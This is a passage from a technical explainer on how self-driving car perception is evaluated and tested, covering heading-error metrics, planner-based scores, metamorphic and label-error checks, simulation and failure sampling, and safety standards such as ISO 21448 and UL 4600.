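mAP is the AP averaged over object classes and distance limits. The sum covers five errors: position, size, heading, velocity and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Each error is capped at 1, which for heading means 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, so a mean heading error of 60 degrees lowers the score no more than one of 58 degrees.

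| Heading error | KITTI weight | Waymo weight | nuScenes error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2° | 0.9997 | 0.989 | 0.03 |
| 10° | 0.992 | 0.944 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.57 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 3.14 |

Suppose a detector finds 100 parked vehicles, with headings 2 degrees off for 97 of them and reversed for the other three. The mean error is

(97 × 2° + 3 × 180°) / 100 ≈ 7.3°

A detector that is off by 7.3 degrees on all 100 vehicles has the same mean error. But the three reversals are more dangerous, because they make a vehicle's forecast path point the opposite way.

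Waymo's weight falls in a straight line as the error grows, so it averages 0.959 for both detectors. Both lose about 1.3 points out of 100 on the nuScenes score. KITTI's weight distinguishes them, at 0.970 for the detector with three reversed headings and 0.996 for the other. The median error would be misleading, since it is only 2 degrees for the detector with the reversals. Developers should therefore report the share of reversed headings separately.

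Detectors reverse a vehicle's heading often enough to matter. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Vehicle Orientation for Self-Driving Applications*, Cui, Chou and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit trained a detector on nuScenes data with several losses. One was a sine loss like SECOND's, which doesn't distinguish front from back. Their own "flip-aware" loss also trains the network to estimate the probability that it has reversed the heading.

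| Loss | AP | AOS | Mean error, ignoring reversals | Mean error, counting reversals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sine | 59.5 | 39.8 | 2.1° | 60.2° |
| Flip-aware | 60.7 | 57.9 | 1.7° | 9.6° |

The two versions have almost the same AP, but their AOS differs by 18 points. If the flip-aware version's large errors were all near-complete reversals, the gap between 1.7 and 9.6 degrees implies that it still judged about 4% or 5% of vehicles to be facing the wrong way. Its mean error for moving vehicles was only 2.2 degrees, so nearly all of these vehicles were stationary or barely moving.

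### Scores that reflect the effect on driving

Two errors can have the same IoU, centre distance and heading error, but one can be more dangerous than the other. Suppose a parked van's centre is 2.5 metres to the right of the car's path. If the van is parallel to the road, its near side is 1.5 metres from the path. If it is parked at an angle of 10 degrees, its nearest corner is only 1.04 metres away. A detector that reports the angled van as parallel overestimates the gap by 46 centimetres, so the car may clip it. A detector that reports a parallel van as angled makes the car give it too much room.

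Support distance error is the difference between the true and estimated distances from the car to the nearest parts of an object. Deng, Qi and colleagues at Waymo introduced it in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021). They found that boxes limit how accurately this distance can be estimated, because real vehicles have rounded corners. The size of the error is 46 centimetres in both van examples, so developers also need to know its direction.

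*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that takes direction into account. The score drops when the predicted box fails to cover the object as seen from the car, or when the near side of the box is further from the car than the object is.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes scoring a missed object by the hardest braking it would require. A car travelling at 50 km/h must brake at about 1 m/s² to stop for a stationary van 100 metres away, but at 4.8 m/s² if the van is 20 metres away.

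Planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Philion and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), measures how much detection errors change the car's plan. A planner runs once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones. Each time, it gives a probability for every place the car might be at each future moment. PKL adds up the differences:

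PKL = Σ over time of Σ over places of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the planner gives a place when it uses the labelled objects, and q is the probability when it uses the detected ones. Suppose the car could be in only two places, behind the cyclist or beside her, at one future moment. With the labelled objects, the planner gives these places probabilities of 90% and 10%. If a small position error changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%, the PKL is 0.002. If the detector misses the cyclist and the probabilities become 20% and 80%, the PKL is 1.15.

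The PKL score depends on the planner. A planner that ignores cyclists would give a score of zero even if the detector missed them all. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore advises comparing such scores only when they come from the same planner.

### Do these scores predict collisions?

Researchers can check a score from recorded data against closed-loop simulation, in which the software drives a simulated car and its decisions affect what happens next. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, did this for 16 lidar detectors in the CARLA simulator. They tested each detector on 36 routes with the same tracker and planner. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the simulation results, ignoring the sign. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completed with penalties for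 collisions and traffic violations.

| Measure | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| KITTI's AOS | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Average change in planned path | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Weighting AP by heading did not make it better at predicting collisions, and the change in the planned path predicted them less well than the ordinary scores did. Giving nearby objects more weight raised AP's correlation with collisions to 0.955. The study did not test PKL or support distance error themselves. It also used only one planner, and a planner that relies more on headings could give different results.

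The 16 detectors came from eight designs, each saved at two points in training, one of them halfway through. A high correlation across such a mixed group doesn't show that the score can be used to choose between two good detectors.

Liao and colleagues report that their score combined with the nuScenes score has a correlation of 0.925 with simulated collisions, compared with 0.806 for the nuScenes score alone and 0.699 for mAP. This supports taking the direction of an error into account, although the researchers who designed the score also produced the evidence.

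### Scoring subgroups

An overall score mostly reflects common conditions. In the nuScenes driving dataset, 11.6% of the labelled frames were recorded at night. If a detector finds 95% of vehicles by day but only 60% at night, and traffic is equally dense at both times, it still finds 91% overall. Developers can expose such weaknesses by scoring each condition and type of object separately.

Caesar and colleagues did this by object type for a lidar detector and a camera detector with almost identical overall scores.

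| Average precision (%) | Lidar detector | Camera detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten classes | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| Cars | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Pedestrians | 59.7 | 37.0 |
| Bicycles | 1.1 | 24.5 |
| Traffic cones | 30.8 | 48.7 |

The breakdown showed that the lidar detector failed almost completely on bicycles and was weak on cones, which would matter at roadworks. The two detectors differed partly because the camera detector was trained on extra examples of rare classes. Both are long out of date, but an average score can hide the same kind of failure in a newer detector.

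Small subgroups can also produce false alarms. Waymo's validation set has 202 scenes, only 23 of them at night, and frames from the same scene are too similar to count as separate evidence. If a developer checks 40 subgroups and flags any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, about two will be flagged even if the detector has no weakness. A second set of recordings can show which results were due to chance.

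The scoring tools don't give separate scores for every useful subgroup. Waymo's benchmark breaks results down by object type and distance, so a developer who wants a score for roadworks at night has to find and mark those scenes first.

### Changing a scene in a known way

A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks that the output responds as it should, so it needs no labels. Tian and colleagues applied the idea to driving networks in *DeepTest* (2018), for example by adding fog and rain to camera images and checking that the steering angle stayed about the same.

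Zhou and Sun (2019) tested the lidar perception in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They scattered random points outside the area in which the software looks for obstacles, which should not have affected detection inside it. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) recounts that even a few such points could make the software miss nearby obstacles. Adding ten points made obstacles disappear in 27 of 1,000 tests, and adding 1,000 points did so in 335. The test is unlikely to raise false alarms, because points off the road can't hide a car on it.

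More recent tests make more complicated changes. *TigAug* (2025) moves traffic lights in real images or changes their state, and checks that the detector's output changes to match. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into tests.

Mirroring is particularly useful for errors of direction. In a mirrored scene, every distance to the left becomes the same distance to the right, and every heading changes sign. On the street from the earlier example, the detector should give these results:

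| Object | Original scene | Mirrored scene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclist swinging out | 2.0 m to the right, heading 15° to the left | 2.0 m to the left, heading 15° to the right |
| Parked van | 2.5 m to the right, heading 0° | 2.5 m to the left, heading 0° |
| Oncoming car | 3.5 m to the left, heading 180° | 3.5 m to the right, heading 180° |
| Arrow sign | Keep left | Keep right |
| "SLOW" painted on the road | Readable | Leave out of the comparison |

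If the detector gives the van a heading of 0° in the original scene and 180° in the mirrored one, at least one heading is wrong. The test can't show which, and it misses the error if the detector gets the van's heading backwards in both scenes.

The comparison needs some tolerance, such as 30 centimetres and 5 degrees. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which describes tests that add and remove vehicles, warns that requiring an exact match causes many false alarms because boxes shift slightly.

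Mirroring reverses lettering, which is a problem in these tests as it is in training images. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) avoids this by mirroring a simplified map of the scene that contains no text. A test on camera images can cover the words or exclude the affected signs.

Mirroring a scene also switches the side of the road that traffic uses, so software designed only for countries that drive on the right may misjudge lane directions without being faulty. A reversed vehicle heading is more worrying because it suggests that the detector infers which way a vehicle faces from its lane rather than from the vehicle itself. Such a detector would misjudge the heading of a vehicle like the pickup that a tow truck pulled backwards through Phoenix.

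### Rules that compare frames

A parked car can't turn round in a tenth of a second, so developers can find heading errors by searching a recording for vehicles that move slower than 0.5 m/s but appear to change heading by more than 90 degrees between frames. A run-time monitor can apply the same rule. However, the rule detects only headings that flip, so it misses the error if the software reports a van as facing backwards in every frame.

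With recorded data, a test can use later frames to check earlier ones. If a parked van later drives off, its direction of motion shows which way it was facing while parked, and the test can count every earlier frame in which the software had it facing the opposite way. To avoid a false alarm when a van backs out of its parking space, the test can wait until the van has driven about 20 metres.

*Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video* (2026) applies a similar rule to labels for the recording car's own manoeuvres. It adds up the car's turning over each stretch of video:

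heading change = ∫ (turn rate − sensor bias) dt

The sensor bias is the turn rate the sensor reports when the car is standing still. If a car turns left at 15 degrees a second for 6 seconds, its heading changes by 90 degrees, which fits the label "left turn" but not "lane change". The researchers removed 1,747 stretches of data that broke such rules. Some of these labels may have been correct, since a car that changes lanes on a sharp bend also turns through a large angle. Most of the sampled alarms from Kang and colleagues' checks, described earlier, were real errors.

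### Searching for wrong labels

Sometimes an apparent detector error is really a mistake in the labels. If a labeller overlooked a pedestrian, the test counts a correct detection of her as a false alarm. Checking places where a detector confidently disagrees with the labels can reveal such mistakes.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) collected new, high-quality labels for pedestrians in KITTI and found that at least 18% of the original labels were missing or inaccurate. The automatic methods it tested for finding these errors missed up to 66% of them. Careless relabelling can also add more errors than it removes.

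The number of false alarms depends on how much disagreement counts as an error. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a low threshold brings in many ambiguous cases, while a strict one leaves fewer but clearer errors. An apparent false alarm can also reveal a real labeling error. In tests with different rates of label errors, *AutoVDC* (2025), a label checker based on vision-language models, repeatedly flagged 39 KITTI labels that turned out to be wrong in the original dataset.

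Some position errors affect many labels in the same way. A spinning lidar may take a tenth of a second to scan the scene, during which a car at 90 km/h moves 2.5 metres. If the labelling process doesn't correct for the time at which the laser hit each object, the box ends up in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports labels misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, with fast-moving objects affected most. These errors changed benchmark scores by more than the usual improvement from one leading detector to the next, so a small lead on a leaderboard may not show that a detector is better.

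The direction in which a vehicle later drives off can reveal that its label has a reversed heading. A search for misplaced boxes won't find this error, because the box covers the right space.

### A recording does not react to the car

In a recording, the other road users and the camera move as they did on the original drive, whatever the software decides. Suppose the software commands braking at 3 m/s² where the recorded driver kept a steady speed. After two seconds, the car should be 6 metres further back, but the images still show the road from the original position. A van recorded behind the car doesn't slow down either, so a simulated replay may count a rear-end collision that a real driver would have avoided.

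Scores on recorded data can be misleading. *iPad* (2025) compared training snapshots of a driving network and found that those with better collision scores on recorded traffic tended to do worse in closed-loop simulation. The paper suggests that this may be because recorded road users don't react to the car being tested.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the distance between a model's planned path and the recorded driver's path did not reliably predict how well the model drove in simulation. The rank correlation was −0.36, which could easily be due to chance. The score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks planned paths for problems such as collisions and leaving the road, was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. Recorded data can therefore help rank driving models if the score measures the right things.

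A test on recorded data can't show how an error builds up, because the recording contains only the views from the path the original driver took. On a real drive, if the software places the lane 10 centimetres too far to the right, the car steers slightly right, and its cameras then record the lane from a new angle. The next estimate may correct the error or make it worse.

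## How do simulation and road trials find rare failures before release?

Developers let new software drive, first in simulation and then on real roads, with fewer safeguards at each stage, because a recording can't show what happens after the software chooses differently from the original driver. Rare failures are the hardest to find this way. A fault that appears once in a million encounters can go undetected through every stage and still turn up soon after a whole fleet has the software.

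### From replayed logs to limited service

Suppose engineers have retrained a detector to find traffic cones further away. The new release typically goes through five gates.

| Gate | What happens | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replayed logs | The software processes recorded drives | Anything that depends on the car's own actions |
| Simulation | The software drives on simulated roads | Errors that only real sensor data would cause |
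| Closed course | A real car meets staged hazards on a private track | Situations that nobody staged |
| Road driving with a safety driver | A trained person watches and can take over | Failures too rare for the test mileage |
| Limited service | A few driverless cars operate in a few places | Failures that are rarer still |

*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) quotes Waymo as saying that each software change goes through simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. In simulation, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo runs the candidate release through a set of conflict scenarios and scores each run for collisions and serious injuries.

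Track tests also supply scenarios for simulation. Waymo (2022) explains that it most often creates a scenario by staging it on a track, for instance by having a pedestrian break away from a group and walk in front of the car. Engineers then reproduce the recording in simulation and change the positions or speeds until only an urgent manoeuvre would avoid a collision.

Waymo can approve a software release with limits. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company can release software to the fleet in phases, cap the total mileage, divide that mileage between cities, and exclude conditions such as denser fog. Managers weigh twelve criteria together, and none takes priority, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. If a release isn't ready, Waymo delays it while engineers address the critical issues, according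 to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

A phased rollout catches common faults much better than rare ones. If a fault occurs once every million miles and the first phase covers 100,000 miles, the chance of seeing it in that phase is less than 10%. Waymo's fleet was covering two million miles a week in late 2025, and at that rate the same fault would occur about twice a week.

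### Game engines, rebuilt scenes and world models

To test perception in simulation, developers need the images and lidar points that the car's sensors would record. The oldest method uses a game engine. Artists build streets and vehicles as three-dimensional models, and the engine draws each camera's view and calculates where each laser pulse would land. Engineers know the exact position and heading of every object, and they can turn a van round with one command.

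The drawback is that the images look artificial. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) warn that if developers train a detector on simulated images, the failures they find in simulation may not match those on real roads.

Another method rebuilds a scene from a recorded drive. Gaussian splatting, for example, represents the street as a huge number of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the redrawn scene matches the recorded images. The result looks realistic near the original route. But Waymo (2026) says in a post on its new simulator that the images degrade when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the recording lacks the necessary views. If the recorded car stayed behind a parked van, its cameras never saw the road directly in front of the van.

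A learned world model fills such gaps by generating what is likely to be there. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the simulated car's driving, the road layout, the traffic signals and other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a vehicle driving in the wrong direction. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded.

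Detail generated by a world model can look plausible and still be wrong. For example, the model might give a thin chain more lidar points than a real sensor would return, and the detector would pass a test it should fail. Waymo calls its model's output highly realistic but publishes no measurement of how far it differs from real sensor data.

### A small model of perception errors

Developers can also skip the sensor data. The simulator already knows where every object is, so a perception error model takes the true list of objects and adds mistakes like those of the real system:

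perceived objects = true objects + errors

The rest of the driving software then has to handle the altered list. This method avoids drawing and processing images, which makes a simulation require about ten times as much computation, according to Innes and Ramamoorthy.

A small model of this kind can cover one parked van. The software processes ten frames a second, and in each frame it either detects the van correctly, misses it or detects it with its heading reversed. The table gives invented probabilities for each outcome in the next frame.

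| Now | Next: correct | Next: missed | Next: reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Missed | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Reversed | 5% | 0% | 95% |

For each frame, the simulator draws the next state at random. It then deletes the van from the list, turns its box by 180 degrees, or leaves the box in place with a small position error. Misses last one second on average, and reversals last two. Over a long simulation, the van is missing from 4.7% of frames and reversed in 1.9%.

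A simpler model would delete the van from the same 4.7% of frames but choose each frame independently. Both models would score the same on a test that counts missed frames, but they imply very different dangers.

| The van is missing for a given | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 frame | 1 in 21 | 1 in 21 |
| 5 frames | 1 in 4.5 million | 1 in 33 |
| 10 frames | 1 in 20 trillion | 1 in 55 |
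| 15 frames | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 94 |

In 15 frames, a car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres, its full stopping distance. A miss that long would almost never happen if errors were independent, but it happens in about 1% of 15-frame periods if errors persist from frame to frame. In the model, the van also appears to face backwards for the whole of 1 in 85 one-second periods, which matters if it pulls out during that second.

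Innes and Ramamoorthy give an example in which a detector finds an obstacle in 99% of images, checks 20 images a second and causes a crash only if it misses the obstacle for a full second. They calculate a crash probability of 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰. The example shows why random testing finds so few failures, but it assumes that a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. If one obstacle in a million is of a kind the detector never finds, the true probability is at least 1 in a million.

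### What error models have found

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of persistent missed detections on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light. Detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

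Piazzoni and colleagues got a different result from a test with a pedestrian crossing the road, which they designed to imitate the Tempe crash. The software detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track of them and treated them as a new object. When this happened in about half of the frames, the software couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed, didn't predict the crossing and didn't brake. Frequent short errors were therefore dangerous when the software had to predict that an obstacle would enter the car's path, though fairly harmless when the obstacle was already there.

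Those researchers chose the error rates by hand. A later study, *PEM* (2023), estimated them by running Apollo's perception software on the nuScenes recordings and comparing its output with the labels. It divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, with four levels of visibility, and fitted separate error rates for each combination. The fitting also used data from neighbouring zones, so a zone with few examples got rates similar to those around it.

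The study then ran three scenarios 500 times for each set of sensors. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which the study treats as seriously as a collision.

| Scenario | Front camera | Lidar | Camera, lidar and radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
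| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but it misjudged the pedestrian's position, so the planner didn't predict the collision. These figures come from one front camera with old open-source software, so they are weak evidence of how a modern car with many cameras would perform.

The model in *PEM* can't simulate the detection of an object that isn't there. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network that can. It also reproduces errors that affect several objects together, and a typical camera error in which one vehicle appears as several boxes at different distances. The researchers searched the network's plausible errors for the ones most harmful to a planner trained on human driving, and raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85%. Because they picked the worst cases, that figure measures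 how fragile the planner is and does not predict crashes on the road.

### Three million runs to see one failure

If a scenario fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N random runs is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a failure happens once in 1,000,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once reaches 95% after about 3 million runs. In the study of a commercial truck described below, a random run took about 47 seconds, so 3 million runs would take one machine four and a half years and cost about $47,000 at the study's rate of $1.20 an hour. A company with a thousand machines could finish in less than two days. It could afford this for one scenario, but not for thousands after every software change.

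Estimating the failure rate takes even more runs than seeing one failure. With random sampling, the typical relative error is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of runs and p is the probability of failure in each run. If p is one in a million, an estimate with a typical error of 1% takes about 10 billion runs.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose a car hits a cyclist only if three independent things coincide: a van hides her, the sun is low, and the software reverses the van's heading. If each has a probability of 1%, all three coincide once in a million runs. Engineers can raise each probability to 50%, so that one run in eight fails. Each failure then gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation:

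weight = (0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008

A set of 1,000 runs should produce about 125 failures. Adding up their weights and dividing by 1,000 estimates the true failure rate, 1 in 1,000,000, with a typical error of about 8%. Random sampling would need more than 100 million runs to match that accuracy.

The method fails if the biased runs leave out some of the dangerous cases, a problem that *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also describes. For example, if the car also hits cyclists in heavy rain but the simulation never includes rain, the estimate will be too low, and engineers will not be able to tell from the results.

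Innes and Ramamoorthy used an automated search to bias a simulation towards dangerous detection failures. In the simulation, a car followed another vehicle that suddenly braked, and an error model trained on KITTI images determined in each frame whether the car detected the vehicle. In each round, the search ran 100 simulations, picked out the most dangerous, and adjusted the detection probabilities to make similar runs more likely. After ten rounds, it had lowered the probability of detection when the cars were close and left it almost unchanged at safe distances.

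| Method | Crashes in final runs | Estimated crash probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detection probability fixed at 50% | 77 of 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Learned bias | 52 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed 50% rule produced the most crashes but the worst estimate, because nearly all its crashes required extremely unlikely sequences of missed detections. Even the better estimate shouldn't be read as a real crash rate, because the error model sampled each frame independently, given the vehicle's type, position, rotation and visibility, and didn't include weather or time of day.

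*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also covers subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into more common steps. If 1 run in 100 brings the car within 5 metres of a cyclist, 1 in 100 of those brings it within 1 metre, and 1 in 100 of those ends in contact, the probability of contact is 1 in 1,000,000. Engineers can estimate the probability of each step with a few thousand runs by restarting the simulation from the runs that reached the previous step.

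### Adaptive stress testing on a commercial truck

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary, a second piece of software that tries to make the car crash by adding errors to what it perceives. Reinforcement learning rewards the adversary for causing a collision with errors that are as likely as possible:

score = sum of log(probability of each error) − penalty

The adversary's penalty is zero if the vehicles collide. Otherwise, it grows with the closest distance between them, so the adversary can learn from near misses before it has caused a crash.

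Until recently, researchers had tried this mostly on simple academic driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied it to the planning software of Torc Robotics, a driverless-truck developer that funded the work. Another vehicle cut in front of a simulated truck while the adversary shifted where that vehicle appeared to be. The researchers also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which uses the same type of network as many image generators. This method generates patterns of error, keeps the most dangerous 30%, retrains the network on them and repeats.

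| Method | Final runs | Collisions | Computing cost per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 284 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 9 | $0.52 |

The reported computing effort covers only the final runs. Including 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing took 14 hours and the diffusion method took 17, while the random runs took 26 hours and found no failures. A basic model of human driving crashed in 40% of random runs, so a method that finds failures in such a model may not find them in commercial software.

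The 284 collisions found by adaptive stress testing were of limited use because the method tends to find one way to cause a crash and repeat it, and the errors it used were far less likely than those the diffusion method used. The nine collisions found by the diffusion method were more varied. To avoid four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

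To make the results useful to engineers, the researchers sorted the error patterns from adaptive stress testing into three groups and calculated a typical pattern for each. These patterns caused collisions again in every scenario tested. Errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors.

The study's main weakness is the realism of its simulated sensor errors. It assumed a typical error along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, which is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. Warner and colleagues treat this as a limit that a real sensor must meet, and argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. But the probability score is calculated as if the errors at each moment were independent. A real sensor could stay within the limit and still be wrong in the same direction for two seconds, which would be extremely unlikely according to the score. The study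 didn't test missed vehicles or wrong headings, and it didn't compare its simulation with real driving.

### What a fleet can find

Cars already on the road can supply cases that nobody thought to simulate. In silent running, often called shadow mode, a car runs new software alongside the version that is driving. The new version receives the same sensor data but can't steer or brake. The car saves a clip when the two versions disagree, for example about which way a parked van is facing.

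A fleet that covers two million miles a week and has one disagreement every 1,000 miles would save 2,000 clips a week, so software has to sort them before people review them. Silent running also can't find errors that both versions share. If neither version detects a chain across a driveway, there is no disagreement to record. Like a replayed log, silent running can't show what would have happened after the new software's first different decision.

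When a safety driver takes over, engineers can simulate the next few seconds without the intervention to see whether the car would have crashed. Favarò and colleagues describe a similar use of near misses at Waymo, which combines real collisions with simulated outcomes of real events to predict its collision rate. Engineers can also create new tests by varying the details of a near miss. If a cyclist swung out in front of the car near a van, combining five cyclist speeds, five turn times and four distances to the van gives 100 tests.

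A safety driver reacts only to what looks dangerous from inside the car. If a position error merely makes the car give a van extra room, the driver doesn't take over, even though the same error could cause a crash on another street.

Driverless cars have no human driver to notice poor driving, so Waymo uses a model called the Critic to search driving logs for it. Engineers generate better alternatives and use them to train the Driver, the model that drives the car. They then test the new version in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.

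According to Waymo, the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. This is efficient, but a flaw in that model could affect all three. If the foundation model overlooks closed lanes marked by widely spaced cones, the Driver may enter one, the Critic may fail to flag the mistake, and the Simulator may rarely generate such a lane. Human reviewers, crash reports and complaints from outside the company are therefore still valuable.

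### Measuring the gap between simulation and road

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is a paired test. Engineers record a real scene, rebuild it in the simulator and run the same perception software on both versions. They compare individual errors as well as overall scores, because a detector might find 95% of vehicles in both versions but miss different ones. The simulator would then be a poor predictor of what the detector will miss on the road.

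Perfect agreement between real scenes and their simulated versions is weak evidence about rare failures. If all 1,000 pairs in a test agree, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 that engineers may be looking for.

Error models have a similar problem. *PEM* notes that properly validating a model learned from real data would take physical tests, so developers often check only that its errors have the right size and distribution. The best error model in Innes and Ramamoorthy's tests captured only part of what makes the detector fail. It scored 0.78 at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

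### Why known cases aren't enough

Tests built from past failures show whether old faults have come back, but not how the software handles situations the tests don't cover. Engineers who keep improving the software until it passes may also fit it to those tests.

The number of tests or failures can also be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes 52 reported scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects irrelevant to the car's driving.

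Some failures that reach the road involve ordinary situations. The software Waymo released to its fleet in August 2025 made some cars drive on after they had stopped or slowed for a school bus. Any American test list should include school buses, but a test that ended when the car stopped would have missed this fault. Waymo later sent its whole fleet a fix for freeway construction zones, but cars then entered closed lanes again.

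Developers reply that they also track how quickly new kinds of failure appear. Among the signs that Favarò and colleagues list is the rate at which Waymo discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A standard statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, shows why that rate is useful:

chance that the next case is a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all cases seen

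If engineers have collected 1,000 dangerous cases and 30 types have appeared only once, the chance that the next case is a new type is about 3%. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide cases into types. It also applies only to the conditions in which they collected the cases, so a low chance of new types on city streets is weak evidence of a low chance on freeways or in snow.

World models can produce scenes that no car has recorded, such as Waymo's simulated tornado and elephant. But a person or another program still has to specify each scene, and unusual combinations of ordinary things are harder to think of than something exotic like an elephant.

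Waymo says that no amount of simulation, manual driving or testing with a safety driver can replace the experience of driving with nobody at the wheel. This is a good reason to expand slowly and monitor the cars closely. It also means that passengers and other road users will be present when some faults first appear.

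## What must a developer show before its perception counts as safe enough?

Testing can't prove that a perception system never makes a mistake, so the developer has to argue that the remaining mistakes are rare and mild enough for the roads where the car will drive. The developer usually makes this argument in a safety case, which starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Several standards describe what a safety case should cover, but they let the developer set most of the pass marks. Countries differ on whether anyone outside the company has to read the case before the car carries passengers.

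### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic faults, covers cases such as a car driving between two cones into a closed lane because a memory chip in its lidar has failed. The current, second edition dates from 2018. The standard grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could regain control. For the highest grade, the target is less than one random hardware failure leading to the hazard per 100 million hours of operation.

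If every chip works and the network simply doesn't recognise cones 40 metres apart, there is no fault to find. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards of this kind. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Cones in daylight, which the car handles | Cones at night, which the car missed in a test |
| Unknown | An untested closure that the car would handle | An untested closure that the car would enter |

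The developer reduces the set of known hazardous scenarios by improving the software or by excluding the conditions that cause them from the operational design domain. To reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, it has to search for new ones in simulation and on the road. Nobody can count the undiscovered scenarios, so the developer sets its own criterion for how much risk is acceptable and how much testing is enough.

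Neither standard focuses on neural networks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, known as ISO/PAS 8800, fills part of this gap. Its first edition came out in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. It covers errors caused by training data or network design, but ISO notes that it doesn't detail specific methods such as deep neural networks, which nearly all perception systems use.

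UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, covers the safety case for a whole driverless product. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists topics that the case must address, and it requires an independent assessment and measurements after release to check whether the claims still hold. It prescribes no particular tests and sets no pass marks.

AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for writing the machine learning part of the safety case. Its six stages are scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each ends with a piece of the argument and the evidence for it.

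### Why 95% of frames is a weak requirement

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for stop signs. Hawkins also led the work on AMLAS. He starts with the number of missed stop signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, then derives requirements for the network:

- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the right place, in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
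- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
- Its mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare.

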